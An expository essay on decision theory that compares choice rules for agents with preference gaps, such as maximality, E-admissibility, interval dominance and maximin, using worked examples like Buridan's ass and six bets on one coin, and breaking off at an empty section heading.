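# Choice rules for agents with preference gaps

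## Preference gaps, menus and choice rules

A choice rule takes an agent's preferences and the available options, and returns the options that the agent may choose. Economics and decision theory mostly use only one such rule. The standard theory assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Under this theory, an agent facing finitely many options can always choose one that is at least as good as every other.

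Many agents don't have complete preferences. Someone comparing two jobs may be unable to rank them because she knows too little about the jobs or her own tastes, or because the jobs differ in too many respects. A family or a board may be unable to rank its options because its members disagree. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, cite economists, beginning with Robert Aumann in 1962, who saw no reason why a rational person's preferences should be complete. Without completeness, several rules could replace the standard one.

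### The small-improvement test

A customer at an ice cream counter has no preference between pistachio and mint. She also has no preference between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips. But when only the two mints are available, she always takes the one with chips. The case comes from *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025), a proposal for artificial agents that lack preferences about when people shut them down.

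Indifference can't explain the customer's choices. If she were indifferent between pistachio and plain mint, any option she preferred to plain mint would also be one she preferred to pistachio. But she prefers mint with chips to plain mint and does not prefer it to pistachio. She has a preference gap, which is a lack of preference that remains when one of the options is slightly improved or worsened. A sweetening of an option is an improved version that the agent prefers to the original, and a souring is a worsened version.

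If an agent is indifferent between two options, even a slight improvement to one will make the agent prefer it. A preference gap remains after some slight improvements, though a large enough change may close it. Thornley says he would prefer the pistachio if the shop put raisins in the mint, and he calls preferences like his locally incomplete. The artificial agents he proposes would have globally incomplete preferences, meaning that no improvement or worsening, however large, would give them a preference between lives of different lengths.

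On Thornley's definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X when offered the two, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. Choices from a single pair therefore cannot distinguish indifference from a preference gap, because they look random in both cases, but choices from three pairs can. In Ok and Tserenjigmid's example, a person picks A over B half the time and A over C half the time, but always picks B over C. Nobody with complete and consistent preferences who randomises only between equally good options would choose this way, because they would have to be indifferent between A and B and between A and C while preferring B to C. Eliaz and Ok (2006) had already used this point in *Indifference or indecisiveness* to argue against the common belief among economists that the preferences a person reveals by choosing must be complete.

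Experimenters do not always try to distinguish indifference from a preference gap. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, showed 138 people 50 sets of two to four options, each option a pair of £10 gift cards, and let them tick as many as they liked. A subject who had ticked everything in the set drawn for payment got one of its options at random, so anyone with a real favourite had a reason not to tick the rest. Gerasimou then fitted complete preferences to the answers. The fit met his own threshold for 100 of the 138 subjects, and 83% of those 100 showed at least one indifference. But some of these indifferences may well be gaps, because the analysis would classify a subject who had a gap between two options and ticked both as indifferent or, if her other choices revealed the gap, as having made a few mistakes.

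The test predates the experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces it to Leonard Savage in 1954 and to Duncan Luce, who in 1958 credited a version to Howard Raiffa. Philosophers have since applied it to value, arguing that two good careers need not be equally good even if neither is better. Critics explain such cases in several other ways. One career may be better without our knowing it. "Better" may be vague in the way "bald" is, so that one of the standard relations holds but it is indeterminate which. Or, as Ruth Chang argues, there may be a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being on a par. These explanations mostly matter less for choice than for value, since an agent with no preference either way still has to do something. Ignorance is the exception, because if the apparent gap hides a complete ranking, it may be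 sensible to estimate that ranking instead of using a rule made for gaps.

*The argument from small improvement is a red herring* contains an objection that is harder to set aside. The test assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. One could instead keep completeness, drop transitivity and say that the customer is indifferent in both of her pistachio comparisons. Her choices alone don't settle which assumption to drop, so the test needs an independent reason to keep transitivity. This seems right for ice cream customers, but the objection doesn't apply where an agent's preferences come from utility functions in the way described below, since those preferences are transitive by construction.

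### Preferences, menus and undominated options

An agent weakly prefers X to Y, written X ≽ Y, when it finds X at least as good as Y. It strictly prefers X to Y when X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. It is indifferent when both hold, and it has a preference gap when neither does. Completeness requires that at least one hold for any two options, so an agent's preferences are incomplete exactly when it has a gap.

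A preference gap and an indifference are formally different, but observed choices reveal the difference only if there is a suitable third option. Ok and Tserenjigmid therefore work with preferences on which an agent counts as indifferent between two options whenever both compare in the same way with every other option. Under that convention, there is no gap between pistachio and mint if they are the only options that exist, which is why examples about gaps so often include a sweetened or soured option.

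A menu is the set of options available at one time. A choice correspondence records which options the agent may choose from each menu, and it can list more than one. For example, the customer may choose either flavor from a menu of pistachio and mint. Gerasimou's tick boxes are a direct way to collect such a record, and an observer can learn a good deal about the agent's choice rule from a record that covers every menu.

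An option is best on a menu if it is at least as good as every option there. It is undominated, or maximal, if the agent prefers no other option on the menu to it. With complete preferences, the best options and the undominated options are the same. Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, notes that a best option is always undominated, but in general an undominated option need not be best. The menu of pistachio and mint has two undominated options and no best one, but the customer can still choose by taking an undominated option.

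### From one utility function to a set

Suppose a single utility function u gives each option a real number, and the agent prefers one option to another exactly when its number is higher. Let X be pistachio, Y mint and Y+ mint with chips. The customer lacks a preference between X and Y and between X and Y+, so u(X) = u(Y) and u(X) = u(Y+), which means u(Y) = u(Y+). But she prefers Y+ to Y, which requires u(Y+) > u(Y), so no function can meet all three conditions.

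A single utility function can reproduce the customer's choices if we add a threshold δ, so that the agent prefers one option to another only when its utility is higher by more than δ. Ok and Tserenjigmid use a model of this kind, which goes back to Luce, for people who cannot notice small differences. If δ = 1 and the utilities are 0 for mint, 0.75 for pistachio and 1.5 for mint with chips, the customer prefers mint with chips to plain mint but has no preference between pistachio and either of them.

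The repair works only for narrow gaps, though. Since the customer does not prefer pistachio to mint, pistachio lies at most δ above it. If the mint is sweetened twice, and she prefers each version to the one before, it rises by more than 2δ and ends up more than δ above pistachio. Two noticeable improvements are therefore always enough to close a gap of this kind. Many gaps seem wider. Someone torn between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist (the example is Joseph Raz's) might count each of ten successive rises in the lawyer's salary as a noticeable improvement and still not prefer the law after the tenth.

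Gaps of any width can be represented by a set of utility functions, called the agent's utility set, where X ≽ Y when u(X) ≥ u(Y) for every function u in the set. The agent prefers X to Y when at least one function scores X higher and none scores Y higher. It is indifferent when every function scores the two equally, and it has a gap when one function scores X higher and another scores Y higher. Ok and Tserenjigmid give a minimal case in which the options are pairs of numbers. Neither (0, 5) nor (5, 0) is at least as high as the other on both numbers, so there is a gap between them. Adding one to each number in (5, 0) gives (6, 1), which is better than (5, 0) but still has a gap with (0, 5).

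Such a set can arise in two ways, which *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) distinguishes as "indecisiveness in tastes" and "indecisiveness in beliefs". An agent undecided in its tastes has one probability distribution and several utility functions. An agent undecided in its beliefs has one utility function and several probability distributions, and each score is the expected utility of an option under one of those distributions. Unanimity works the same way in both cases.

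### Four options with two scores

Most of what separates the choice rules shows up already with two utility functions, u₁ and u₂, and four options.

| Option | Score under u₁ | Score under u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 10 |
| z | 4 | 4 |
| x⁻ | 9 | −1 |

Options x and y each score high on one function and low on the other, while z scores in the middle on both. The option x⁻ is a souring of x that scores one point lower on each function.

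The four options make six pairs, and the agent has a preference in only one of them, x over x⁻. The other five pairs (x and y, x and z, y and z, x⁻ and y, x⁻ and z) are gaps, because u₁ and u₂ disagree on each. They are gaps and not indifferences because the agent prefers x to x⁻ but has no preference between y and either of them, as with the pistachio and the two mints. The same is true of z.

All of these gaps are local, and we can measure their widths by adding the same amount to both scores of one option. The agent prefers x to z once the amount added to x reaches 4, because (14, 4) is at least as high as (4, 4) on both scores and higher on one. It prefers x to y once that amount reaches 10. If z is improved instead, the agent prefers z to x once the amount reaches 6.

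### Six rules

Given a menu and a utility set, the rules are these.

- Maximality permits all and only the undominated options.
- E-admissibility permits an option if and only if it is optimal under at least one function in the utility set (or one probability in a set of probabilities).
- Interval dominance rejects an option only if its highest score is below another option's lowest score.
- Maximin permits the options whose lowest score is highest.
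- Minimax regret permits the options whose largest regret is smallest, where an option's regret under a function is the distance between its score and the highest score that any option on the menu has under that function.
- The Hurwicz rule permits the options with the highest value of α × (lowest score) + (1 − α) × (highest score), where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1, the pessimism index.

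Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, defines maximality, E-admissibility, interval dominance and a form of maximin for an agent with a set of probabilities. Before applying any of these rules, he removes each option that another option matches or beats in every state. Interval dominance as listed omits this step, so it can permit a dominated option. The formulas for maximin, minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule are Denœux's for an agent who knows nothing about which state of the world obtains, with utility functions in place of his states.

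Maximin, minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule are completions, meaning they rank or tie any two options and leave no gaps. The minimax regret ranking holds only for a given menu, because an option's regret depends on the other options available. Maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance leave gaps open and may permit several options between which the agent is not indifferent.

The rules also differ in which comparisons between scores they require. Maximality and E-admissibility compare options under one function at a time, so doubling every score under u₂ would not change which options they permit. Maximin, the Hurwicz rule and interval dominance compare a score under one function with a score under another, so they make sense only if the two functions share a scale. Minimax regret needs at least a common unit. If an agent has one utility function and several probability functions,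 the scores are already on a common scale. For an agent torn between two tastes, or a committee of two people, a common scale is a substantial assumption, and any doubts about comparing the two tastes or people also apply to a rule that depends on it.

"Optimal" can mean best on the menu or highest-scoring under a particular utility function. The two senses coincide for an agent with a single function, but they differ on the menu of x and y. Option x is optimal under u₁ but not best, because u₂ ranks y above it. No option on that menu is best. Troffaes uses the word more widely, for whatever a given criterion selects. The safe usage is to say "best" for the first sense and to call an option optimal only under a named function or under some function in the set.

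The rules have much in common, but they can still rank options differently. Denœux applied several of them to an invented table of five stocks and three economic scenarios, and maximin, minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule with α = 0.5 each put a different stock first. He calls such conflicts "disturbing" and turns to axioms to help choose between the criteria. The following sections present decision problems on which the rules disagree.

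## Sen's chooser: picking an undominated option when none is best

Maximality lets an agent choose any option as long as it prefers no other option on the menu to that one. The economist Amartya Sen has long defended the rule, including with the example of Buridan's ass, the donkey that could not decide between two haystacks and starved. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) prefers to suppose that the ass could not rank the haystacks. Most tellings make it indifferent, but he points out that an indifferent ass would have no reason to hesitate, since it would lose nothing by taking either one.

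We can give the haystacks the scores of x and y from before, (10, 0) and (0, 10), and let starving, s, score (−5, −5). Both utility functions rank s last, so the ass prefers either haystack to s, but it has a gap between x and y. No option is best, because neither haystack is at least as good as the other. Both are undominated, so maximality permits either and rules out only s. An ass that refuses to choose unless some option is best ends up with s.

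Sen remarks that one of the stacks in the lecture was very likely larger or more luscious, so the ass is probably just ignorant. He calls a gap "tentative" if more information or reflection could close it, and "assertive" if it survives complete reasoning. His example of an assertive gap concerns Ashraf, an opponent of terrorism who can prevent either the destruction of the historic city of Nineveh, in which nobody would die, or the killing of a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf may reason as far as anyone can and still find neither outcome at least as good as the other, while ranking many other pairs firmly. For example, he would let Nineveh be destroyed to save the whole of Syria. Sen holds that Ashraf may act either way. Ashraf's case is a cleaner test of maximality than the ass's, because the ass could have estimated which stack was larger.

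### When the best and the undominated options coincide

Sen calls a best option "optimal" and an undominated one "maximal". For an agent with transitive preferences, choosing a maximal option never conflicts with choosing an optimal one, which removes one objection to replacing the second rule with the first.

Suppose b is best on a menu, meaning that b ≽ w for every option w on it. If the agent strictly preferred some w to b, then b ≽ w would be false. So b is undominated, whether or not the agent's preferences are transitive.

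Suppose b is best and m is an undominated option on the same menu. Since b is best, b ≽ m. If m ≽ b were false, the agent would strictly prefer b to m, and m would be dominated. So m ≽ b. For any option w on the menu, b ≽ w, so m ≽ w by transitivity. Therefore m is also best.

If preferences are transitive, the two rules therefore permit different options only when no option is best. Without transitivity, they can differ even when a best option exists. For example, an agent that is indifferent between b and m and between b and w, but has a gap between m and w, has one best option, b, and three undominated ones.

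An undominated option is also much easier to find than a best one. Suppose an agent starts with any option on a finite menu and moves to a preferred one whenever there is one. If its preferences are transitive, it never returns to an option it has left, so it must eventually stop at an undominated option. Sen showed that it is enough for the agent's strict preferences to contain no cycles, which is a weaker condition than transitivity. *Optimization and Beyond* (Jitendranath 2024) takes this result from Sen's 1997 paper *Maximization and the Act of Choice*.

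### Treating every gap as indifference

Sen's 1997 paper also shows that an agent can follow maximality by choosing a best option under a different relation. Write X ≽⁺ Y whenever the agent does not strictly prefer Y to X. This relation keeps every strict preference and turns every gap into an indifference. On every menu, the best options under ≽⁺ are the undominated options under ≽, because both are the options to which the agent strictly prefers nothing else on the menu.

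The copying doesn't work in the other direction. If there is a preference gap between x and y, the set of best options on the menu of x and y is empty. But the set of undominated options on a two-option menu is never empty, whatever the relation, because two options cannot each be strictly preferred to the other.

Unlike ≽, the relation ≽⁺ is not transitive. The souring x⁻, with scores (9, −1), is a counterexample. The agent has gaps between x⁻ and y and between y and x, so x⁻ ≽⁺ y and y ≽⁺ x. Transitivity would then require x⁻ ≽⁺ x, which is false because the agent strictly prefers x to x⁻. No single utility function can represent ≽⁺, for the same reason that none could represent the ice cream customer. If we added x⁻ ≽⁺ x to make the relation transitive, x⁻ would tie with x, and the agent could choose the soured version with the original still available.

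Reading "not worse" as "at least as good" causes a further problem. Under the strong Pareto principle, an outcome is better overall than another if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Hedden notes in *Parity and Pareto* that many famous writers replace "at least as good" with "not worse", and that the altered principle makes betterness cyclic. Three people who all have the agent's preferences over x, x⁻ and y are enough to produce a cycle.

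| Outcome | Ann gets | Bea gets | Cal gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | y | x⁻ |
| B | x⁻ | x | y |
| C | y | x⁻ | x |

A is better than B for Ann and not worse for the other two, so the altered principle puts A above B. It puts B above C because of Bea, and C above A because of Cal. Maximality avoids this cycle because it uses ≽⁺ only to determine which options the agent may take, never to derive a new strict preference.

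Jitendranath distinguishes two readings of Sen's rule. On the first, being undominated is enough to justify choosing an option. On the second, the agent treats its unranked undominated options as if they were equally good and picks a best one. Both readings permit the same options, but the second needs some reason for treating unranked options as equally good.

### Preferences that depend on the menu or the chooser

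Sen thinks people's preferences often change with the menu, although the agent's preferences have stayed fixed in the discussion so far. In his 1997 paper, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host put her in the most comfortable chair, but she won't rush to take it herself, so her preference depends on who chooses. In his 1993 article *Internal Consistency of Choice*, a diner takes nothing when only one apple is left in the basket, although she would happily take an apple if there were two.

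No fixed preferences could make the diner choose this way under maximality. If she prefers having nothing to having an apple, the apple is dominated on every menu that includes having nothing, however many other apples there are. Sen lets the preference relation vary with the menu and applies maximality to the relation for each menu. The proofs above still hold, because each concerns a single menu. Alternatively, we could keep preferences fixed by treating taking the last apple and taking one of two apples as different options. But if we can redescribe options freely, we can make almost any pattern of choice look consistent.

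Menu-dependent preferences are easy to confuse with a menu-dependent rule such as minimax regret. An agent that has the fixed scores from the four-option example and follows minimax regret chooses x from the menu of x and z, because the largest regret is 4 for x and 6 for z. Adding y raises the largest regret of x to 10 and leaves that of z at 6, so the agent chooses z. Its preferences have not changed, because its two utility functions score x and z as before. The diner's preference between an apple and nothing does change, and the choice under maximality changes with it. An observer who sees only the choices might not be able to tell the two explanations apart.

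### Whether maximality permits too much

Jitendranath thinks maximality is too permissive, and that an agent who must choose between unranked options may have no justified choice. Jitendranath calls this situation a hard choice. The main example is Sophie's choice, in which a guard in a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie that one of her two children will live and that she must choose which. She cannot rank the two outcomes, so maximality permits both, but Jitendranath finds it counterintuitive that she has a justified choice.

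The intuition is powerful, but I doubt that it concerns permission. Maximality implies only that neither choice goes against Sophie's preferences. The choice may still be hard, and she may still grieve over it. In William Styron's novel, the SS doctor threatens to take both children if she will not choose. This third option puts her in the position of Buridan's ass, and a rule that permits none of the three options gives her no reason to avoid the worst one.

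The formal version of the objection combines maximality with two principles. One is that there are hard choices, meaning menus from which no option is justified. The other is that if a menu is not a hard choice, and choosing between a new option and any option permitted from that menu is not hard either, then adding the new option does not create a hard choice. Jitendranath proves that the three claims are inconsistent. But if an agent's preferences are transitive, the second principle is unnecessary. Every finite menu then has an undominated option, so maximality alone implies that no finite menu is a hard choice. The proof therefore does not settle whether hard choices exist. Jitendranath says that assuming they don't exist begs the question, but assuming they do begs the question against Sen.

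Jitendranath replies to the story of the ass that the harm of starving gives the animal a reason to rank the stacks equally. Each stack is then a best option, so the ass doesn't need maximality. But the harm of starving doesn't show how the stacks compare with each other. Suppose a farmer adds a handful of hay to one of them. An ass that ranked the stacks equally would now have to take the larger, while an ass with a preference gap might still take either, and starving is just as bad for both.

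If further inquiry could close the gap, Jitendranath recommends inquiry over picking. Jitendranath's example is a doctor treating COVID-19 who cannot rank prescribing and not prescribing a cocktail that includes chloroquine, because the trials are inconclusive. Sen calls this kind of advice an evasion, since the question is what to do at the moment of decision. The doctor can keep reading trial results but must still either prescribe the drugs to today's patient or not. If waiting is possible, it is one of the options, and maximality permits it unless the agent prefers another option to it.

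Jitendranath is more lenient towards agents with cyclic preferences. An agent that prefers a to b, b to c and c to a may choose any of the three, even though it will prefer another available option to whichever one it chooses. Jitendranath defends this partly with a principle about adding options: if the agent may choose one option from a menu, and may choose a new option over that one, then it may choose the new option from the enlarged menu. This principle conflicts with maximality when the agent has preference gaps. Maximality permits y from the menu of x and y, and permits x⁻ from the menu of y and x⁻. The principle would then permit x⁻ from the menu of all three, even though the agent prefers x to x⁻. An agent that follows maximality therefore has to reject the principle, which seems a minor loss, because the principle treats gaps as though they were transitive.

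A more practical complaint is that maximality may exclude very little. From the menu of x, y, z and x⁻, it removes only x⁻. It keeps z, which the philosopher Isaac Levi would reject because z is not the top option under either utility function or any weighted average of them. Sen replies to critics of incomplete rankings that a reasoned choice need not be a best one, and that a partial ranking settles a lot. Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft would have disagreed about the ideal society to follow slavery, but both could firmly rank abolition above slavery. This is a good answer to someone who insists on a best option, but it does not show that every undominated option is a reasonable choice, which Levi denies.

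### Parity and two senses of "at least as good"

The philosopher Ruth Chang objects to maximality's starting point, arguing in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?* (2012) that a justified choice must rest on a comparative relation between the options. Being undominated may not supply one, because "not worse than" describes only how two options fail to relate, and Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, does not count such negative facts as comparisons. If two options are incomparable, then on her view practical reason cannot justify choosing either over the other. Sen sees no such failure, because it is definitely false that x is at least as good as y, and definitely false that y is at least as good as x.

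Chang doubts that people like Ashraf face incomparable options, so she does not conclude that they are stuck. In *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), she argues that no bearers of value are incomparable. She holds that the options in apparent counterexamples are still comparable because they are on a par, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good.

If she is right, Sen's examples may not favour maximality over choosing a best option. Qizilbash (2002), in *Rationality, comparability and maximization*, distinguishes two notions of "at least as good as" and suggests that cases of parity do not necessarily help Sen. For example, suppose the phrase covers parity as well as better and equal. If no options are incomparable, then x is at least as good as y in this wide sense whenever y is not better than x. The wide relation is then the same as ≽⁺, and every undominated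 option is best in the wide sense.

Sen and Chang would then permit the same options for different reasons. Parity supplies the reason that the second reading of Sen's rule lacked, since the agent no longer has to pretend that gaps are ties. But the wide relation is still not transitive, and two options that are both best in the wide sense need not be equally good. The agreement also depends on no two options being incomparable. If two options are incomparable, neither is at least as good as the other in either sense, so an agent offered just those two has no best option. Maximality would permit either, while Chang's view would leave the agent without a justified choice.

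## Six bets on one coin: how the rules nest

Troffaes gives an example with an undominated option that Levi would reject, and it also distinguishes most of the other rules. An agent must take one of six bets on a single coin toss, knowing only that the probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. The payoffs are in utility, so they already reflect any dislike of risk.

| Bet | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Lowest expected payoff | Highest expected payoff |
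|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

If the probability of heads is p, bet 3 has an expected payoff of 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, which rises from 2.28 to 2.70 as p rises from 0.28 to 0.70. Each value of p gives all six bets a score in this way, as one function in a utility set would. The agent therefore has a utility set with one function for every p in that range. Because the agent is undecided only in its beliefs, all the scores are on one scale.

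Each bet's expected payoff changes at a constant rate as p changes, so it is lowest at one end of the range and highest at the other. For the same reason, a bet that is better than another at both ends is better throughout the range. The agent prefers bet 1 to bet 6 and bet 5 to bet 4. The other thirteen of the fifteen pairs are gaps.

The agent could avoid the gaps by settling on a single value of p and maximising expected payoff. Bet 2 is then best if p is below 0.4, bet 3 if p is between 0.4 and 2/3, and bet 1 if p is above 2/3. An agent that settled on 0.39 would choose differently from one that settled on 0.41, though it knows nothing about the coin that would justify picking one number over the other.

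### What each rule permits

E-admissibility permits only bets 1, 2 and 3, because only they have the highest expected payoff at some probability in the range. Maximality also permits bet 5. It rejects only bets 4 and 6, because the agent prefers some other bet to each of them. Interval dominance rejects a bet if its highest expected payoff is below another bet's lowest. The largest of the lowest expected payoffs is bet 5's 2.35, and only bet 4, with a highest expected payoff of 2.30, is below that, so interval dominance permits bet 6 as well.

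Maximin picks bet 5. Maximax, the Hurwicz rule with α = 0, picks bet 2, the bet with the highest possible expected payoff.

Levi and the defenders of maximality disagree about bet 5. The agent prefers no single rival to it, because each rival has a lower expected payoff at some probability in the range. Bet 5 does better than bet 1 when p is below 0.5875, bet 2 when p is above 0.4125, bet 3 when p is below 0.35, bet 6 when p is below about 0.60, and bet 4 throughout the range. But at every probability at least one rival has a higher expected payoff than bet 5, since bet 2 does better whenever p is below 0.4125 and bet 3 does better whenever p is above 0.35. Bet 5 comes closest to the highest expected payoff at p = 0.4, where bets 2 and 3 are both worth 2.40.

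Under maximality, an option must do at least as well as each rival at some probability, which can differ from rival to rival. Under E-admissibility, it must do at least as well as all its rivals at a single probability. These requirements are the same when there is only one rival, so the two rules always agree on menus of two options.

Maximality and E-admissibility both reject bet 4. Maximality rejects it only because bet 5 is better at every probability in the range. No other single bet is, so maximality would permit bet 4 if bet 5 were off the menu. E-admissibility would still reject it, because at every probability at least one of bets 2 and 3 is better.

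### Why interval dominance keeps bet 6

Bet 1 is worth 4p and bet 6 is worth 4.4p − 0.3, so bet 1 is ahead by 0.3 − 0.4p. This lead shrinks from 0.188 at p = 0.28 to 0.02 at p = 0.70, so bet 1 is better at every p in the range. Interval dominance does not rule out bet 6, because it compares only bet 6's highest value, 2.78, with bet 1's lowest, 1.12. But bet 6 is worth 2.78 only if p = 0.70, and then bet 1 is worth 2.80.

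The comparison would make sense if the bets were on two different coins, each with an unknown probability of heads between 0.28 and 0.70 and no known connection between them. Bet 1's coin could then have p = 0.28 while bet 6's has p = 0.70, and the agent would have no reason to prefer bet 1. When the probabilities can vary separately, interval dominance and maximality reject the same options. But if all the bets depend on one coin, interval dominance ignores what the agent knows about how their values vary together.

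Troffaes first removes any bet that another bet matches or beats in every state. That step would not remove bet 6, which pays more than any other bet if the coin lands heads. Bet 6 is worse than bet 1 only given what the agent believes about the coin.

### The nesting proof

In the example, maximality permits every bet that E-admissibility permits, and interval dominance permits every bet that maximality permits. Troffaes proves that this holds in general. He also proves that E-admissibility permits every option that maximax permits, and that maximality permits every option that maximin permits. The proof below restates his for any utility set under which each option has a lowest and a highest score. To set ties aside for now, let maximality reject an option only if some other option scores higher under every function in the set.

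Suppose d is a maximax choice, and let u be a function under which d gets its highest score. Under u, any other option e scores no more than its own highest score, which is no more than d's. So no option beats d under u, and d is E-admissible.

Suppose d is E-admissible, meaning it is optimal under some function u. No option scores higher than d under u, so none scores higher than d under every function, and maximality permits d.

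Suppose interval dominance rejects d because the lowest score of some option e is above the highest score of d. Then e scores higher than d under every function, so maximality rejects d too. Interval dominance therefore permits every option that maximality permits.

Finally, maximality permits every maximin choice d. It would rule d out only if some option e scored higher than d under every function. But then d would score below e under the function that gives e its lowest score, so d's lowest score would be below e's, and d would not be a maximin choice.

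There is no fifth step from maximin to E-admissibility, since bet 5 is a maximin choice and is not E-admissible.

Ties can break the nesting because an agent prefers one option to another if it scores higher under some functions and equal under the rest. On a menu of (10, 0) and (10, −1), E-admissibility permits both because they tie for the top under u₁, but the agent prefers (10, 0). On a menu of (0, 10) and (0, 5), maximin permits both because each has a lowest score of 0, but the agent prefers (0, 10). The nesting holds again if the agent removes dominated options before applying either rule. Ties don't affect the six bets, since none of the comparisons between them is tied at either end of the range.

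Troffaes also mentions that as the agent's beliefs become more definite, E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance can drop options but, ties aside, never add any. Maximin and maximax can switch to an option they had rejected. For example, both reject bet 3 at first, but all five rules would choose it if the agent learned that p is between 0.5 and 0.6.

### Levi and Walley

Levi (1974) introduced E-admissibility in *On indeterminate probabilities*. He thinks of an agent as being in suspense between several probability distributions, any of which it may use to calculate expected utility. An option is E-admissible if it comes top under at least one of these distributions. Otherwise, considerations of expected utility rule it out. Troffaes also cites an earlier paper, from 1952, by the statistician I. J. Good. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*,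 which Levi wrote with Schervish, Seidenfeld and others, credits Savage with a precursor for groups that decide together.

In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi (1999) distinguishes strict Bayesians from quasi Bayesians like himself. Strict Bayesians think a rational agent's probability judgments are always numerically definite, even if the agent can only describe them roughly, while quasi Bayesians think the judgments themselves can be indeterminate. Both require a permitted option to maximise expected utility under some distribution. "Maximalists" permit some options that maximise it under none, and "maximiners" sometimes require such options. Bet 5 is an example, since maximality allows it and maximin requires it. In *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View*, Levi argues that indeterminacy is sometimes the right state to be in, because nobody can defend a change of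 prior probabilities without begging the question unless they can have indeterminate ones. Someone deciding between two priors presumably needs a position that does not already assume one of them.

In Levi's theory, E-admissibility is the first test, and other considerations, including safety (which he calls security), then apply to the options that pass. Of bets 1, 2 and 3, bet 3 has both the highest guaranteed payoff (2, against 0 for the others) and the highest minimum expected payoff (2.28). So a cautious agent who follows Levi's theory would take bet 3, while one who follows maximin would take bet 5.

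Maximality, under that name, comes from the statistician Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. As Troffaes presents it, Walley's approach starts from the prices an agent would pay. The most the agent would pay for a bet is the bet's lowest expected value, and it prefers one bet to another when it would pay a positive price to swap. It would pay up to 0.05 to swap bet 4 for bet 5, because the swap gains at least that much at every probability in the range. It would pay nothing to swap bet 5 for bet 3, because the expected gain could be anything from −0.07 to 0.35. Nor would it pay to swap bet 5 for any other bet on the menu. An agent that has bet 5 and considers swaps one at a time would therefore keep it.

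The agent can be sure that some other bet is better than bet 5, but that is not enough to reject bet 5, because the agent can be just as sure that some other bet is better than bet 3, which Levi permits. Bet 1 pays more than bet 3 if the coin lands heads, and bet 2 pays more if it lands tails. Bet 3 is a compromise between the two states. A defender of maximality can ask why a compromise between states is acceptable and a compromise between probabilities is not.

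Levi has a good answer here. His sets of probabilities are convex, meaning that they contain every weighted average of their members, so an agent that considers 0.28 and 0.70 permissible also considers every probability between them permissible. Bet 5 loses at each of these compromise probabilities too. It comes closest at p = 0.4, where it falls 0.05 short.

Levi's rule, E-admissibility, gives a less comfortable answer when the stakes are larger. Suppose an agent knows nothing about the coin and can choose a bet that pays 10 on heads, a bet that pays 10 on tails, or 4.9 for certain. Whatever the probability of heads, one of the bets has an expected utility of at least 5, so the rule does not permit the agent to take the 4.9. Someone who thinks caution about unknown probabilities can be reasonable will probably count this against the rule. A defender can reply that the payoffs are in utility,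 which already accounts for aversion to risk. But aversion to not knowing the probability is a different attitude, and utility need not include it.

One standard test of rationality, avoiding a sure loss, doesn't distinguish between these rules. Schervish and colleagues call a bet favourable if the agent would take it and reject not betting, and prove that no finite collection of favourable bets guarantees a loss under E-admissibility, maximality or maximin. If a collection of bets lost money in every state, its total expected payoff would be negative at every probability. At any probability, at least one of the bets would then have a negative expected payoff and so could not be favourable.

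### What pairwise comparisons leave out

Maximality uses only the agent's preferences between pairs of options. Schervish and colleagues argue that relying on these preferences alone loses information about the agent's probabilities. Suppose a second agent thinks that p is either 0.28 or 0.70, and nothing in between. If one bet is better than another at both values, it is also better at every value between them, so the two agents have the same strict preferences between every pair of bets on this coin. Maximality therefore permits them the same bets from every menu. But E-admissibility permits bet 3 only to the first agent, because the second has no probability between 0.4 and 2/3.

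Schervish and colleagues work only with convex sets, so they would exclude the second agent, but they show that information is lost even with convex sets. Their example has three states and three bets. The first bet pays 0.2 for certain, the second pays 1 in the first state and nothing otherwise, and the third, g, pays −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2 in the three states. If the first two states have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the expected payoffs are 0.2, p₁ and 0.2 − 2p₁ + p₂, so g is at least as good as the certain 0.2 only if p₂ is at least 2p₁.

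One agent's set contains the probabilities where p₁ is at most 1/3 and p₂ is below 2p₁, plus the part of the boundary p₂ = 2p₁ where p₁ is above 0.2 and at most 1/3. The bet g never comes top in this set, because it can match the certain 0.2 only on the boundary, where the second bet is worth more than 0.2. Another agent's set is the same but also includes the point p₁ = 0.2, p₂ = 0.4. All three bets are worth 0.2 there, so g ties for the top and is E-admissible.

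No choice between two bets reveals whether the extra point is in the set. Suppose one bet is better than another at every probability in the smaller set. Its advantage can't be negative at the extra point, which lies on the boundary, or on either side of it along the line p₂ = 2p₁. Since the advantage changes at a constant rate along that line, it could be zero at the extra point only if it were zero along the whole line. But part of the line is in the smaller set, where the advantage is positive. So the bet is also better at the extra point, which means the two agents have the same strict preferences and maximality treats them alike. This remains true if every mixture of the three bets is on the menu.

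The example depends on a three-way tie at a single point, and it is hard to imagine anyone needing to know whether that point was in an agent's set. The illustration with two values of p seems more important, because an agent's set may consist of a few distinct opinions with nothing between them. In both cases, the complaint assumes that the set of probabilities contains more information than the agent's pairwise preferences do. Walley could reply that his probabilities only summarise what the agent would pay to swap one bet for another, so two sets that give the same price for every swap describe the same state of mind.

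### An axiom for each rule

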